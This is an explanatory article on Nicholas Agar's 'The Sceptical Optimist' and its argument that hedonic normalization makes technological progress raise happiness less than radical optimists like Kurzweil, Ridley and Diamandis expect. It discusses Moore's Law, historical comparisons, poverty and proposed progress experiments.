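# Nicholas Agar's "The Sceptical Optimist" (2015) on technology and well-being

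## The optimists Agar answers and their forecasts of accelerating progress

*The Sceptical Optimist* (2015), by the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar, is about how much happier technological progress makes people. Agar, who teaches ethics at the University of Waikato, had earlier written mainly on human enhancement, the use of genetic and other technologies to improve people's bodies and minds. *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) defended parents' freedom to make some genetic choices for their children, and *Humanity's End* (2010) argued that enhancement can go too far. The 2015 book moves from enhancement to the machines and medicines around people.

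Agar argues that technological progress makes societies happier by much less than its enthusiasts expect. His main reason is that people accept the technologies they grow up with as normal, a tendency he calls hedonic normalization. On his website, he describes the puzzle behind the book as why people imagine that future technologies would make them much happier when centuries of invention seem to have raised happiness only modestly.

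Agar summarised his argument in an essay for Oxford University Press, *Why a technologically enhanced future will not be as good as we think*, where he told a reader that progress clearly makes things better but that people overstate how much. In an interview with the business publication Founding Fuel, *The Sceptical Optimist*, he went further and said that the search for technological solutions is part of the human condition and that it works. He compared a new technology to the offer of a new car or house, which always has pluses and minuses, and said that anyone who mentions only the pluses is probably deceiving the buyer. Library Journal's review of *The Sceptical Optimist* places the book between radical optimism and Luddism, a blanket hostility to new machines named after the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the early 1800s. Agar also told Founding Fuel that he had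 begun his research on the other side of the debate, assuming that inequality was a technological problem that could be solved by finding out what poor people lack and inventing something that delivers it.

### The radical optimists

Agar uses the term "radical optimism" for the view that accelerating technological progress will soon end poverty, disease and ignorance and make people much happier. The publisher's description of the book quotes him as saying that radical optimism gives technology an "undeserved pre-eminence among all the goals pursued by our civilization". Much of the book discusses how societies should rank technology against their other goals, but his criticism depends on a prior claim about how much happiness technology brings.

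The optimists Agar answers promise rather different things. Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation, which runs competitions for breakthrough inventions, aims for a world in which nine billion people have clean water, nutritious food, affordable housing and first-rate medical care. He and his co-author Steven Kotler wrote that within 25 years everybody could have the resources and knowledge for a fulfilling life, as Allison (2012) reported in *Something To Look Forward To*. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, expects abundance to come from nanotechnology, with miniature robots making goods cheaply and cleanly. Agar's essay for Oxford University Press quotes his forecast of "a radical abundance beyond the dreams of any king". It also quotes two Google executives, Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen, who expect wider internet connections to make people "healthier, safer and more engaged".

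Matt Ridley, a British science writer, argues chiefly from history. In *The Rational Optimist* (2010), he credits prosperity to trade and specialisation, which let people combine their ideas. According to Mann's reading notes, the book's claims include that the world has never been better for the average person, that it will keep improving, and that more money makes people happier on average. The physicist David Deutsch offers an undated principle that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, given the right knowledge. Aaronson cites this maxim in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*.

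Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, gives the most exact dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, reports his forecast that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human being can. He predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created, an event he calls the Singularity.

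Agar's label fits some of these people better than others. Deutsch's maxim is about what is possible, which could still take a very long time to achieve. Ridley's case rests as much on trade as on technology. The philosopher John Danaher, who has written a qualified defence of such views, separates optimists about the present from optimists about the future. In *Techno-Optimism*, he puts Ridley in the first group and Kurzweil, Diamandis and Kotler in the second, though he notes that writers who praise the present tend to be hopeful about the future too. According to Agar's essay for HuffPost, these optimists share a confidence that new technology will solve the problems caused by earlier technology, such as the climate change brought by the Industrial Revolution. Optimists who believe this will accept large risks for the sake of progress, and Agar worries that they have overestimated its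 benefits.

### What the promises are supposed to improve

The return here is subjective well-being, or how good people's lives feel and seem to them. Researchers usually measure it by asking people about their moods or having them rate their satisfaction with life, often from 0 to 10. The two measures can give different results, since someone raising a baby may be tired and irritable for months and still rate life highly.

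Several of the optimists' promises concern objective conditions rather than feelings. An engineer could confirm that nine billion people had clean water without asking any of them how they felt. But much of the promises' appeal comes from imagining how wonderful it would be to live in such a world, and radical optimism as Agar defines it includes the claim he disputes, that people will be much happier.

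An optimist could drop the claim that better conditions make societies much happier and still defend progress on other grounds. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) Danaher treats as the model case for optimism about the present, judges progress by life expectancy, child mortality, equal rights and pollution as well as by happiness. A child who survives an infection has gained something very important even if the country's average mood doesn't change. Agar's argument is directed at the claim about happiness and doesn't dispute gains like this one.

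### Moore's Law and Kurzweil's explanation

The optimists base much of their confidence about the speed of progress on computer chips. Gordon Moore, one of the inventors of the integrated circuit and later chairman of Intel, observed in the mid-1970s that the number of transistors manufacturers could fit on a chip doubled every 24 months. (Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's work.) If a chip has N transistors, one made t years later has N × 2^(t/2). The number grows by a factor of 32 in ten years, 1,024 in twenty, and a little over a million in forty.

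Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, uses an old story about chess to show why such growth takes people by surprise. The game's inventor asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through, the inventor has about four billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square the total is 18 million trillion, and growing that much rice would take fields covering twice the Earth's surface. Kurzweil argues that most forecasters look at the last few years, see something close to a straight line and extend it.

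He applies the same reasoning to technology in general. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice the old rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, the multipliers add up to 2,046, and ten years at each gives 20,460 years of progress.

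Kurzweil thinks progress accelerates because technology is an evolutionary process that continues biological evolution. The methods produced at one stage help to create the next, so each stage arrives faster than the last. As a process becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money and effort, which raises the growth rate itself. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but another then replaces it. On this account, Moore's Law is the fifth such method in computing, after the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, machines with electrical relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide, but he expected computing to keep improving. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years before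 1950 and every year by the time he wrote.

Later work gives this part of the case fair support. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examined six data sets, five of them reaching back to the nineteenth century, and rejected steady exponential growth in all six. The data were consistent with growth with shrinking doubling times, as Kurzweil had said, though the study presents this as a reason to ask whether the trends can last. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* reported on Santa Fe Institute research that found predictable improvement across 62 technologies. Predictable improvement can still be slow, however, and a regular drop in the cost of an industrial product falls far short of the Singularity.

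*What I've been reading, November 2023* (2023) corrects Kurzweil's history, pointing out that stone tools developed over millions of years, rather than the tens of thousands he allows, and that the wheel came after farming. It still accepts his central idea that human progress speeds up over time.

The arithmetic poses a harder problem if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Doublings of 14 years, 7 years, 3.5 years and so on can never add up to more than 28 years, so an unlimited number of them would have to fit inside that span. In *Appendix L*, a critique of Kurzweil, Bess follows shrinking doubling times through fifteen cycles, about 27 years, and arrives at a doubling that takes roughly eight hours. Bess concludes that exponential patterns hold for a while in isolated fields, as Moore's Law did in microchips, but mislead when people project them onto history as a whole.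 Kurzweil does say that growth rates will stay finite and will only look infinite to people today. That removes the paradox, but it means the acceleration must slacken at some point that his curve does not show.

### A law with conditions

In the second chapter, Agar asks whether there is a law of technological progress. He discusses Moore's Law and Kryder's Law, which describes similar doublings in the storage capacity of hard disks, and in one heading he describes exponential improvement "as a conditional law". A conditional law, in the ordinary sense, states what will happen if some condition holds. For example, water boils at 100 degrees Celsius if the air pressure is that at sea level, but at a lower temperature on a high mountain, where the pressure is lower.

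Moore's Law fits that description well. It holds as long as transistors can still shrink and companies keep paying for ever more expensive factories. Kurzweil himself mentions the opinion of Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that the law is merely "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil wanted a deeper cause, but expectations and goals are conditions too, and people can abandon them. One condition has already failed. Kurzweil counted on circuits running twice as fast each time the number of transistors doubled, which would quadruple computing power every two years. That gain in speed largely disappeared around 2005, because smaller transistors no longer ran faster without overheating. Manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip instead, and computing kept improving, but with more work for programmers.

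Kurzweil would answer that a new method always takes over from an exhausted one. The five methods he identifies over a century are evidence for that, but these past successes don't guarantee that a sixth will arrive in time to replace the fifth.

The chapter also distinguishes reflexive from passive improvement. The terms suggest that some technologies contribute to their own improvement, while others improve because of advances elsewhere. Computers would be reflexive, since engineers use today's machines to design tomorrow's chips. Water pumps would be passive, since a better pump does little to help anyone invent the next one. If Agar intends this contrast, it limits Kurzweil's explanation, because the feedback that drives his curve operates fully only in reflexive technologies. Much of what Diamandis promises, such as housing and clean water, would then depend on how much gains in computing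 help slower fields advance.

### Speed and happiness

Agar could accept Kurzweil's claims about accelerating progress and still disagree with the radical optimists, because the speed at which technology improves doesn't determine how much happier it makes people. Moore's Law can support only a premise about present or future facts. In Danaher's analysis, an argument for techno-optimism also needs a premise that those facts are good on balance, judged by some set of values.

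In *How to Think about Progress* (2024), Agar, Whatley and Weijers explicitly separate the two doubts. They warn against exaggerating how quickly technology will advance, and also against expecting too much happiness from breakthroughs even if they do arrive. They coin the term "horizon bias" for the first error, the belief that whatever people can imagine doing with technology must be close at hand. Their example is the cancer researchers of the early 1970s who expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years. But a forecaster who gets every date right can still be badly wrong about how people will feel when the breakthroughs arrive.

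A simple model shows how large that mistake could be. Suppose, generously to the optimists, that every doubling of computing power adds the same amount, b, to people's average satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 10. Forty years of Moore's Law bring twenty doublings, so satisfaction rises by 20 × b. If b is a tenth of a point, the gain is two points, an enormous change for a society. If b is a hundredth of a point, the gain is a fifth of a point, which many people would not notice. Computing power grows about a millionfold in both cases, so we can't work out b from a graph of that growth.

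There is also no guarantee that b stays the same from one generation to the next. In his HuffPost essay, Agar accepts that many new technologies bring considerable benefits to the people who first acquire them. But he denies that these gains can simply be projected onto a whole society, whose later members will never have known life without the invention.

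## Pompeii, the year 1800 and Star Trek: why imagined happiness misleads

Agar thinks people misjudge what later generations gain from an invention because they picture other periods by imagining themselves there. In an essay for Oxford University Press, he uses the historian Mary Beard's description of Pompeii, the Roman town that a volcano buried in 79 CE, where animal dung, rotting vegetables, human excrement and flies covered the streets. According to the University of Cambridge's account of Beard's work, stepping stones let pedestrians cross the fetid water that sometimes ran down the streets. The baths had few plugholes, so bathers probably sat in a mixture of water, sweat, urine and bacteria. A modern visitor who had no way home would be miserable there.

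In his HuffPost essay, Agar discusses how Matt Ridley, one of the optimists, depicts life in 1800, with bronchitic coughs, smallpox, untreated toothache and food that people today would find inedible. Ridley wants his readers to be grateful for the progress since then. Agar agrees that a one-way trip to 1800 would be very bad for someone from the early twenty-first century, but he thinks this reveals little about how people in 1800 felt.

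In the book's fourth chapter, Agar contrasts Ridley's view of historical happiness with that of Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome. In a passage reprinted in *Ancient Rome*, Gibbon wrote that the human race was "most happy and prosperous" between 96 and 180 CE, and he credited the emperors' virtue and wisdom. That period began only 17 years after the destruction of Pompeii, so the people Gibbon considered happiest probably walked through streets much like the ones Beard describes. Roman dirt and disease would horrify a reader of Ridley, but they didn't count for much in Gibbon's judgement, perhaps because he lived before anaesthetics and modern sewers.

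Agar's example from the future is *Star Trek*. Captain Jean-Luc Picard gets a cup of tea by asking a machine for it, and he seems no more excited than people today are when they make tea with a kettle and a tea bag. We can't learn from a television script how future people will feel, but viewers find the crew's indifference believable, even though most viewers would be ecstatic to wake up on the ship.

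### From the traveller's feelings to the native's

In all of these cases someone imagines how they would feel in another period and concludes that the people who live there feel the same. Agar's phrase for this is attitudinal time travel, which means judging life in another period by imagining oneself there with one's present attitudes. Some notation makes the mistake easier to see. Let H(Pompeii, today) be the happiness of a person who lives in Pompeii but grew up today, and H(Pompeii, Pompeii) the happiness of a native. The real gain in happiness since Roman times is:

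H(today, today) − H(Pompeii, Pompeii)

People who imagine making the trip estimate something else:

H(today, today) − H(Pompeii, today)

If the natives minded the filth less than a traveller would, the imagined gain is larger than the real one. Likewise, someone who dreams of waking up on a starship is estimating H(future, today), but the crew's happiness is H(future, future).

*Give thanks for Progress?*, a post on the economics blog The Money Illusion, makes much the same point about phones. A millennial without an iPhone in 2019 would be annoyed, but that doesn't tell us whether people enjoyed the 1960s, when nobody knew of such a thing. Agar also applies the comparison to his readers by imagining a visitor from the year 2525 who is disgusted by the germs in our food and horrified by our diseases. We know the visitor would be partly wrong about us, because most of us eat dinner without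 disgust.

A modern reader's disgust is poor evidence of whether the Romans were happy, but that doesn't prove that they were. H(Pompeii, Pompeii) could have been low for reasons unrelated to dirty streets. Agar told Founding Fuel only that he guessed they were happy, and he acknowledged that their lives contained many injustices and horrors.

### Hedonic normalization

Agar attributes the difference between the traveller and the native to hedonic normalization. He starts from the flexibility of the human mind, which lets people flourish everywhere from the Arctic to the Kalahari Desert, whereas walruses and meerkats would probably not survive swapping habitats. A child who grows up in the high Himalayas comes to find the place normal and later judges any change against that baseline.

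Technologies are also part of the environment people grow up in, so Agar expects children to treat them the same way. He imagines three people looking at a petrol car. An ancient Roman sees a miracle, a New Yorker today sees something boringly familiar, and a resident of Cairo in the twenty-third century sees a primitive, filthy machine. In the Founding Fuel interview he said early motorists described driving as almost magical, while he tries to spend as little time in cars as possible. His children say of iPads, "haven't we always had them?"

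He also gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. People who spent their days marvelling at their machines would not get on with improving their lives, so a failure to normalize would be "profoundly maladaptive". That is plausible for awe, which takes up a lot of attention. It is less secure to infer from people's ability to adapt to new habitats that their happiness adapts too. People can find a place normal and manage well in it, yet still be less happy than they would be elsewhere. The spread of humans across the globe is good evidence that their behaviour is flexible, but weaker evidence that their feelings adjust as much.

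### Adaptation within one life, and two paradoxes

Hedonic adaptation, a better-known idea, is the tendency of one person's happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after a change for better or worse. The philosopher Alex Gregory (2026) introduces it in *Take in Your Hen* with a children's story about an old lady who thinks her house is too small. A wise old man tells her to take in her hen, then her goat, her pig and her cow, and the house gets worse each time. When she turns them all out, the same house feels enormous. Gregory writes that in real life, something that once brought joy eventually brings only indifference. The blogger at The Money Illusion enjoyed seeing the Milwaukee Bucks basketball team go from 40 wins a season to 60, but soon found a nine-point win slightly annoying.

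People can adapt only to changes they have lived through. A woman has adapted if she buys her first smartphone, loves it for a month and then stops noticing it. Her daughter, born ten years later, never feels that thrill. Agar uses normalization to explain the daughter's indifference.

Agar discusses adaptation in the same chapter as what he calls the traditional paradox of progress, presumably the puzzle that living conditions improve enormously while happiness hardly rises. Easterbrook argued in *The Progress Paradox* that almost every aspect of Western life had vastly improved in a century, but that most people felt less happy than earlier generations had. The economist Kelsey O'Connor likewise finds no meaningful link between long-run changes in happiness and economic growth.

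The new paradox, which Agar discusses alongside normalization, seems to be the puzzle from his website. It is partly about forecasting, because people keep expecting large gains that earlier inventions apparently failed to bring. Agar puts it differently in the HuffPost essay, where he says that "predictably happier individuals" need not add up to a predictably happier society. The idea was evidently central to the project, since one trade catalogue's description calls the book *The Paradox of Progress*.

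Pittinsky (2025), in *Does Technological Progress Make People Happier?*, lists social comparison as well as adaptation among the theories that try to explain a gap between progress and happiness. If people mostly care about having more than their neighbours, a technology that everybody owns will leave them no happier, even if nobody's baseline has moved. Normalization, Agar's mechanism, could therefore be real and still explain only part of the gap.

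### Why a population can stay put while its members move

Agar compares the effect of normalization to ageing. Every person ages one year per year, but a population does not, because old people die and babies take their place. In a village of 80 people, one at each age from 0 to 79, the average age is 39.5. A year later everyone is a year older, but the eldest has died on reaching 80 and a baby has been born, so the average is still 39.5. Agar says hedonic normalization is similarly a "reset button" for happiness. People who grow up after an invention start from a baseline that already includes it.

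The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Agar. Suppose an invention adds 1.0 point, on a ten-point scale of satisfaction with life, for everyone who grew up without it, and only 0.2 for everyone born later. If r is the share of the population born later, the average gain is:

1.0 × (1 − r) + 0.2 × r = 1.0 − 0.8r

At first r is zero and the average gain is a full point. The gain falls to 0.6 once newcomers make up half the population, and to 0.2 once they make up all of it.

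Suppose three such inventions arrive one after another and everybody starts at 6.0. A person who never died and kept every gain in full would rise to 9.0, but a society whose members had all grown up with the three inventions would reach only 6.6. An optimist who imagined living through all three would therefore forecast a gain of 3.0 points, five times the society's eventual gain of 0.6.

Agar gave Founding Fuel a similar thought experiment about an immortal who could barely light a fire 10,000 years ago and would find today's machines amazing. Generational replacement "resets the dial", because the people who remember the old conditions die and others grow up with the new ones. But the immortal stays amazed only if a baseline from childhood lasts for thousands of years. If adults adapt fully to new things, the immortal will be as bored by a phone as anyone else, and the undying person in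 the example will also fall back from 9.0. So the contrast between individuals and societies matters most where people adapt only weakly or incompletely within a single life.

The example also assumes that inventions come slowly compared with the lifetime it takes to replace a population. If progress accelerates as Kurzweil expects, several major inventions could arrive while most people still remember life without any of them. A society would then enjoy several sets of first-generation gains at once, for as long as the pace continued. But people who grew up amid constant novelty might come to treat novelty as normal.

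### Smaller gains or none

Agar wrote in his Oxford University Press essay that the Pompeians would doubtless have preferred cleaner streets. In the comments, a reader named Greg Gauthier asked why they would want to improve anything if they were used to the dirt. Agar replied that people can be hedonically normalized to conditions without finding them perfect. The conditions just lower their well-being less than they would lower an outsider's. He objected only that people overstate the benefits of progress.

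This is a good answer, because people can want something without suffering much from the lack of it. A commuter may prefer a seat on the train and still have a good day after standing. Growing up with improvements may even make people want more of them. According to The Hedgehog Review's summary of a later Agar essay, "The Problem of Perishable Progress", people take inherited advances for granted and demand more. So the Pompeians' wish for cleaner streets is compatible with normalization. But on Agar's answer, the dirt may still have made them somewhat less happy, in which case clean streets would have brought a lasting gain.

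In the later Founding Fuel interview, Agar made a much stronger claim. He imagined a new therapy for a common disease. The therapy would at first have a massive effect on a population's happiness, he said, but over time normalization would bring that effect "close to zero".

The weak claim here is that people overstate the gains from technology, and the strong claim is that the gains eventually vanish. For Rome, the weak claim requires only that H(Pompeii, Pompeii) be higher than H(Pompeii, today). The strong claim requires H(Pompeii, Pompeii) to be roughly equal to H(today, today), which would mean that people are about as happy now as they were then, despite all the progress since. If the strong claim were true, the lasting gain in the illustration would be zero instead of 0.2, and the society would return to 6.0.

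Agar's argument supports the weak claim. The time-travel cases reveal a bias in how people estimate happiness, but a benefit can be overestimated and still be real. To establish the strong claim, Agar would need evidence that later generations lose the entire benefit, and examples about Arctic childhoods and tea machines can't provide it.

In most of his writing, Agar also makes only the weak claim. He says in the Oxford University Press essay that normalization erodes "many of these benefits", and in the HuffPost essay that later generations enjoy them "to a lesser degree". In their 2024 book, Agar and colleagues ask readers to temper their expectations, which is also compatible with real gains. The phrase "close to zero" comes from an edited Skype conversation, and he may have been speaking loosely. He doesn't need it for his warning about risk, because someone who overestimates a real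 benefit fivefold can still accept too much danger.

### Pain, hunger and bereavement

A medical therapy is an awkward example for the strong claim, because illness seems much harder to get used to than a gadget. Big Think's *The Well-Lived Life* quotes a Happier Lives Institute report which argues that moving from the iPhone 5 to the 6, 7 and 8 brought no lasting improvement in well-being, because people quickly got used to each new model. The essay later rejects psychology as the main basis for a concept of well-being, but the claim about phones is easy to believe, while the same claim about painkillers would be much harder to believe.

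The food on Ridley's list for 1800 would revolt a modern eater, but it probably tasted fine to people who had grown up on it. An untreated toothache is different, even on Agar's own account. Most people in 1800 had presumably spent much of their youth without toothache, so an abscess was a painful departure from what was normal for them. They may well have got used to living without good dentists, and worried about it less than a time traveller would, but that doesn't mean they got used to the pain.

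The evolutionary argument also suggests that pain and hunger are exceptions. Awe distracts people from useful work, so it helps if the feeling fades. But pain makes people protect an injury and hunger makes them look for food, so anyone who stopped minding either would be in danger. Agar came close to this point when he told Founding Fuel that people generally want the world to stay the same unless they are suffering, in which case they want change.

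Bereavement is harder to judge. *He Shall Laugh*, a book chapter on hedonic adaptation, asks why our ancestors, who lost so many children, weren't miserable all the time. One of its examples is Calvin Coolidge Jr., a US president's son, who died in 1924 from an infected blister on his foot. He had the best medical care in the world, but there were no antibiotics. His father later wrote that the power and the glory of the presidency went with him. Parents in the 1920s knew that infections killed children, but that knowledge doesn't seem to have protected the president from grief.

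We can't infer how earlier generations felt from one father's grief, and parents who expected to lose several children may have found ways to bear it. But people can enjoy most of their days and still be devastated by a death. If a medicine prevents some of the worst days, average happiness can stay higher for generations, even among people who never think about it.

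## Poverty, nuclear power and cancer drugs: how much societies should value innovation

People who expect too much happiness from new technology will accept too much danger to get it. In his Oxford University Press essay, Agar says this tendency makes us "reckless" in pursuing progress. He expects the rush towards an enhanced future to bring many threats of extinction, some perhaps worse than climate change or nuclear weapons.

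People who overestimate an invention's lasting benefit will accept too much risk to get it. As a rough calculation, suppose an invention permanently raises average life satisfaction by B but has a probability p of causing a disaster that lowers it by L. The invention is worth having if B is larger than p × L, so the highest acceptable risk is B/L. If people expect a gain of 1.0 point and a disaster would lower satisfaction by 5, they will accept a risk of up to 20%. If the lasting gain is really 0.2 points, they should refuse any risk above 4%.

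But this assumes that people estimate L correctly. If children treat the conditions they grow up in as normal, they should get used to damage as well as to gadgets. People born into a hotter and dirtier world may mind it less than their grandparents would. If the lasting loss also shrinks to a fifth, from 5 points to 1, the highest acceptable risk is 0.2/1, or 20% again, and the mistake disappears. Agar's argument therefore works best for disasters that kill people, because people can't adapt to their own deaths. For slower damage he needs values other than happiness, and the publisher's description of his book mentions two, social justice and our relationship with nature.

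### Who benefits and who cleans up

In his HuffPost essay, Agar also complains that it is unfair for later generations to get less of the benefit from a technology but have to "tidy up the messes". He gave coal as an example in the Founding Fuel interview, where he called coal-fired power plants "fantastic" but said they had contributed to global warming. A family that got electric light in 1920 was probably delighted, but its great-grandchildren hardly notice the light and have to live with the carbon dioxide from the coal plants.

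The obvious reply is that the great-grandchildren also inherit better tools for cleaning up. When a journalist asked Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, about climate change in 2019, he answered that "you can invent your way out of any box", which Danaher treats as a classic example of techno-optimism. Pinker (2018) is more careful in *Enlightenment Now*, describing climate change and nuclear weapons as unsolved but solvable and saying that practicable long-term plans exist for both. Agar argues in the HuffPost essay that it's wrong just to assume that later generations will manage.

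Danaher gives evidence on each side. The first aluminium drinks cans, in the 1950s, weighed 85 grams, and computer-aided design had cut this to 12.75 grams by 2011. Each can now uses 85% less metal, but total aluminium use falls only if people buy fewer than 6.7 times as many cans. Critics of techno-optimism reply that totals are still rising on most measures, including carbon emissions. Agar and Whatley (2024), in *The Techno-Realist Manifesto*, point out that major corporations have based carbon-neutrality targets on very optimistic forecasts about machines that remove carbon from the air.

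Nobody can repair an extinction, so the reply has no force there. But Agar now seems to put climate change in a different class. He mentions it among threats of extinction in his 2015 essay, but in their 2024 book, Agar and colleagues say it is very unlikely to eradicate humanity and call it a "civilizational problem", one that threatens a way of life across the world. If so, people will still be around to attempt a repair, and the disagreement is about what it would take. Agar and colleagues think people favour technical fixes because these make "fewer awkward requests of us". It's more pleasant to imagine low-carbon burgers grown in a laboratory than to work out how to eat less meat. Pinker could accept some of this, since he credits lawmakers and diplomats as well as inventors with past improvements.

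### Poverty, the Pleistocene and the Sun King

In the title of the book's sixth chapter, Agar says that technological progress won't end poverty. He told Founding Fuel that focusing on the medicine and calories poor people lack was too narrow, and he called poverty "a deeper problem". In the 2020 Project Syndicate interview *Nicholas Agar Says More*, he said that people who imagine future fixes often leave out "the messy human element". His example was the gig economy, in which people find short jobs through apps. Its promoters had said it would turn disempowered employees into flourishing small entrepreneurs.

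The chapter distinguishes ordinary from emergency poverty. In *Poverty*, an introduction to a collection of essays, Schmidtz (2024) shows that the word covers different situations. A poor person may be a young worker who hasn't yet acquired valuable skills, someone who has just lost a job, or a member of a community facing famine. The starving community needs food, but food would do little for the other two. Schmidtz also insists that poor people are agents and not "mouths to be fed".

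Agar also asks whether there were poor people in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago and in which everybody lived by hunting and gathering. Optimists tend to assume that there were. The essay *The Surrender of the Gods, Part 1*, from Roots of Progress, describes human history as a climb out of poverty, from ancestors who ate what they found and owned only what they could carry. The anthropologist Jason Hickel, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Is the world really getting poorer* (2019), argues nearly the opposite about people who lived off their land before European colonisers drove them into mines and plantations. He says they had little money but didn't need it to live well, so it makes little sense to call them poor. A band of hunters who share their food may contain no poor people if poverty means lacking what others in one's society have, but nearly everyone in the Pleistocene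 was poor if it means being unable to save a sick child. Technology can do much more to reduce the second kind of poverty than the first.

Another section discusses how people misunderstand the happiness of Louis XIV of France, the Sun King, who lived in enormous luxury at Versailles but had no anaesthetics or electric light. Drexler promises abundance beyond any king's dreams, and an office worker today already owns things that Louis couldn't have bought. But concluding that the worker must be happier than Louis repeats the mistake about Pompeii. Louis had never known electric light, and he had far more than anyone around him. If part of his happiness came from his rank, technology could not provide that part to everyone.

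The chapter ends with economic and technological trickle-down. Economists use "trickle-down" for the idea that wealth created at the top eventually reaches the poor. Technology trickles down in a similar way when a luxury like the early mobile phone becomes cheap. According to a post on the newsletter Slow Boring, some people lose their jobs to innovation, but everyone benefits over the long term. A rise in average satisfaction can't establish that everyone benefits. If nine people gain two points of satisfaction each and a tenth loses three, the average rises by 1.5 even though the tenth person is worse off.

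In *Technology is the only thing that has ever reduced poverty*, the environmental activist Zion Lights credits technology with longer lives and fewer famines, and warns that resisting it out of fear could entrench poverty. History largely supports her on hunger and early death. Her claim that only technology has reduced poverty is harder to defend, because people can go hungry for lack of wages, which better seeds would not give them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people starved in the Bengal famine of 1943 mainly because they could no longer afford food, although the supply had not fallen very far.

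Agar doesn't want poor countries to go without new technology. When an interviewer at Founding Fuel asked whether giving more people an internet connection differed from producing a seventh version of the iPhone, he said that extending access was "a different category of problem". He called unequal access to very beneficial technology one of the defining problems of the age and wanted governments to act on it. This fits his psychological account well, because people who go online for the first time can expect the gain that a first generation gets from a technology, whereas somebody who replaces last year's phone has little to gain.

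### Experiments with whole societies

In his fifth chapter, Agar argues for technological progress experiments, in which some societies try a technology while others hold back, so that people can compare the effects. He begins with technological progress traps. In the usual sense, a society is in a progress trap when its own ingenuity has created a problem that it can't escape without painful losses. According to the article *Progress trap* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Ronald Wright popularised the term in *A Short History of Progress* (2004), which describes world history as a succession of such traps. Farming, which the geographer Jared Diamond called "the worst mistake in the history of the human race" (quoted in a 2024 TLS review), may be one. It fed more people than hunting could, so once populations had grown, they couldn't go back without mass starvation.

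A society would like to discover a trap before walking into it, so Agar turns to Diamond's natural experiments of traditional societies. In a natural experiment, researchers compare groups that already differ for reasons the researchers didn't control. Small societies that lived apart for centuries found many different ways to raise children or settle quarrels, and an outsider can look at how each turned out. Such a comparison becomes impossible when the whole world adopts a technology within ten years, and a progress experiment would deliberately keep it possible.

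Agar proposes two, on nuclear power and on genetically modified crops. The simplest way to analyse either would be to compare changes:

effect = (change among adopters) − (change among those who hold back)

If life satisfaction rose from 6.5 to 6.8 in the countries that adopted a technology, and from 6.6 to 6.8 in the others, the estimated effect would be 0.1. Researchers would also want to compare electricity prices, deaths from air pollution, harvests and pesticide use.

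Rare accidents would be difficult to study in this way. Suppose a reactor design has a serious accident once in 5,000 years of operation. A country that ran 50 reactors for 20 years would accumulate 1,000 reactor-years and have about an 82% chance of seeing no accident. With a design ten times safer, the chance would be 98%. The neighbours could therefore learn very little from 20 years without an accident about which kind of reactor they were being offered.

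Agar's own theory makes the timing even harder. Twenty years after an invention, a quarter of the 80 people in the earlier example's village will have been born since it appeared. If the invention adds 0.2 points to their happiness and 1.0 to everyone else's, the average gain will be 0.8 points, four times the lasting gain of 0.2. The village would have to wait 80 years to measure the lasting effect, and by then the technology would probably be obsolete.

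Harm can also cross the border between the two groups. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine contaminated pastures in Wales, where some farmers faced restrictions on selling their sheep until 2012. A country that refuses nuclear power and burns coal instead also warms the countries that accepted nuclear power. When harm crosses the border, the people who hold back are no longer a clean comparison, and they haven't consented to the risks they bear. A trial of crops would need wide gaps between fields and separate seed supplies, which are easier to arrange between continents than between neighbours.

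Something like the crop experiment has already happened, unplanned. American farmers have grown modified maize and soya on a large scale since 1996, while European farmers grow very little. A University of Bath blog post blames campaigners for stifling the crops in Europe and treats this as a loss at a time of serious threats to the planet. Ridley wrote a chapter on the crops and "the perils of rejecting innovation" for *Science vs Superstition*, a collection by Panton, Maxeiner and colleagues (2006). The comparison would also depend on which crops companies choose to develop. *Progress in Crisis, Genetic Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* identifies market failures and a shortage of public money, as well as expensive regulation, as obstacles to modified crops that serve social goods. A disappointing result might therefore be due more to the market than to the technology.

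It's also unclear why a government would agree to hold back. *The Next Age of Invention* (2016) quotes Gibbon's remark that the "emulation of so many active rivals" sped up knowledge and industry in eighteenth-century Europe. Its later example is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led the United States to expand research and technical education. States that compete like this will all want to adopt a profitable technology and would rather let another state try a dangerous one.

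Talea Anderson (2015), who reviewed the book for Library Journal, made a related objection. She found it curious that Agar criticises radical optimists for neglecting human nature and then takes a "rather utopian" position himself, with societies working together on clean nuclear power and harmless modified produce. But she added that a touch of the utopian may suit the middle way he proposes. Her generous reading doesn't give any country a reason to volunteer. In a less ambitious version that needs no volunteers, researchers could spend decades comparing France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, with Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023. They couldn't be sure, though, that nuclear power caused any differences they found.

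### The tempo of progress

The final chapter is about how fast a society should pursue new technology (its "tempo of technological progress"), given its other goals. A participant in Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue* says technological and economic progress has slowed over about 50 years, and that if this is a problem, people should find out why and fix it.

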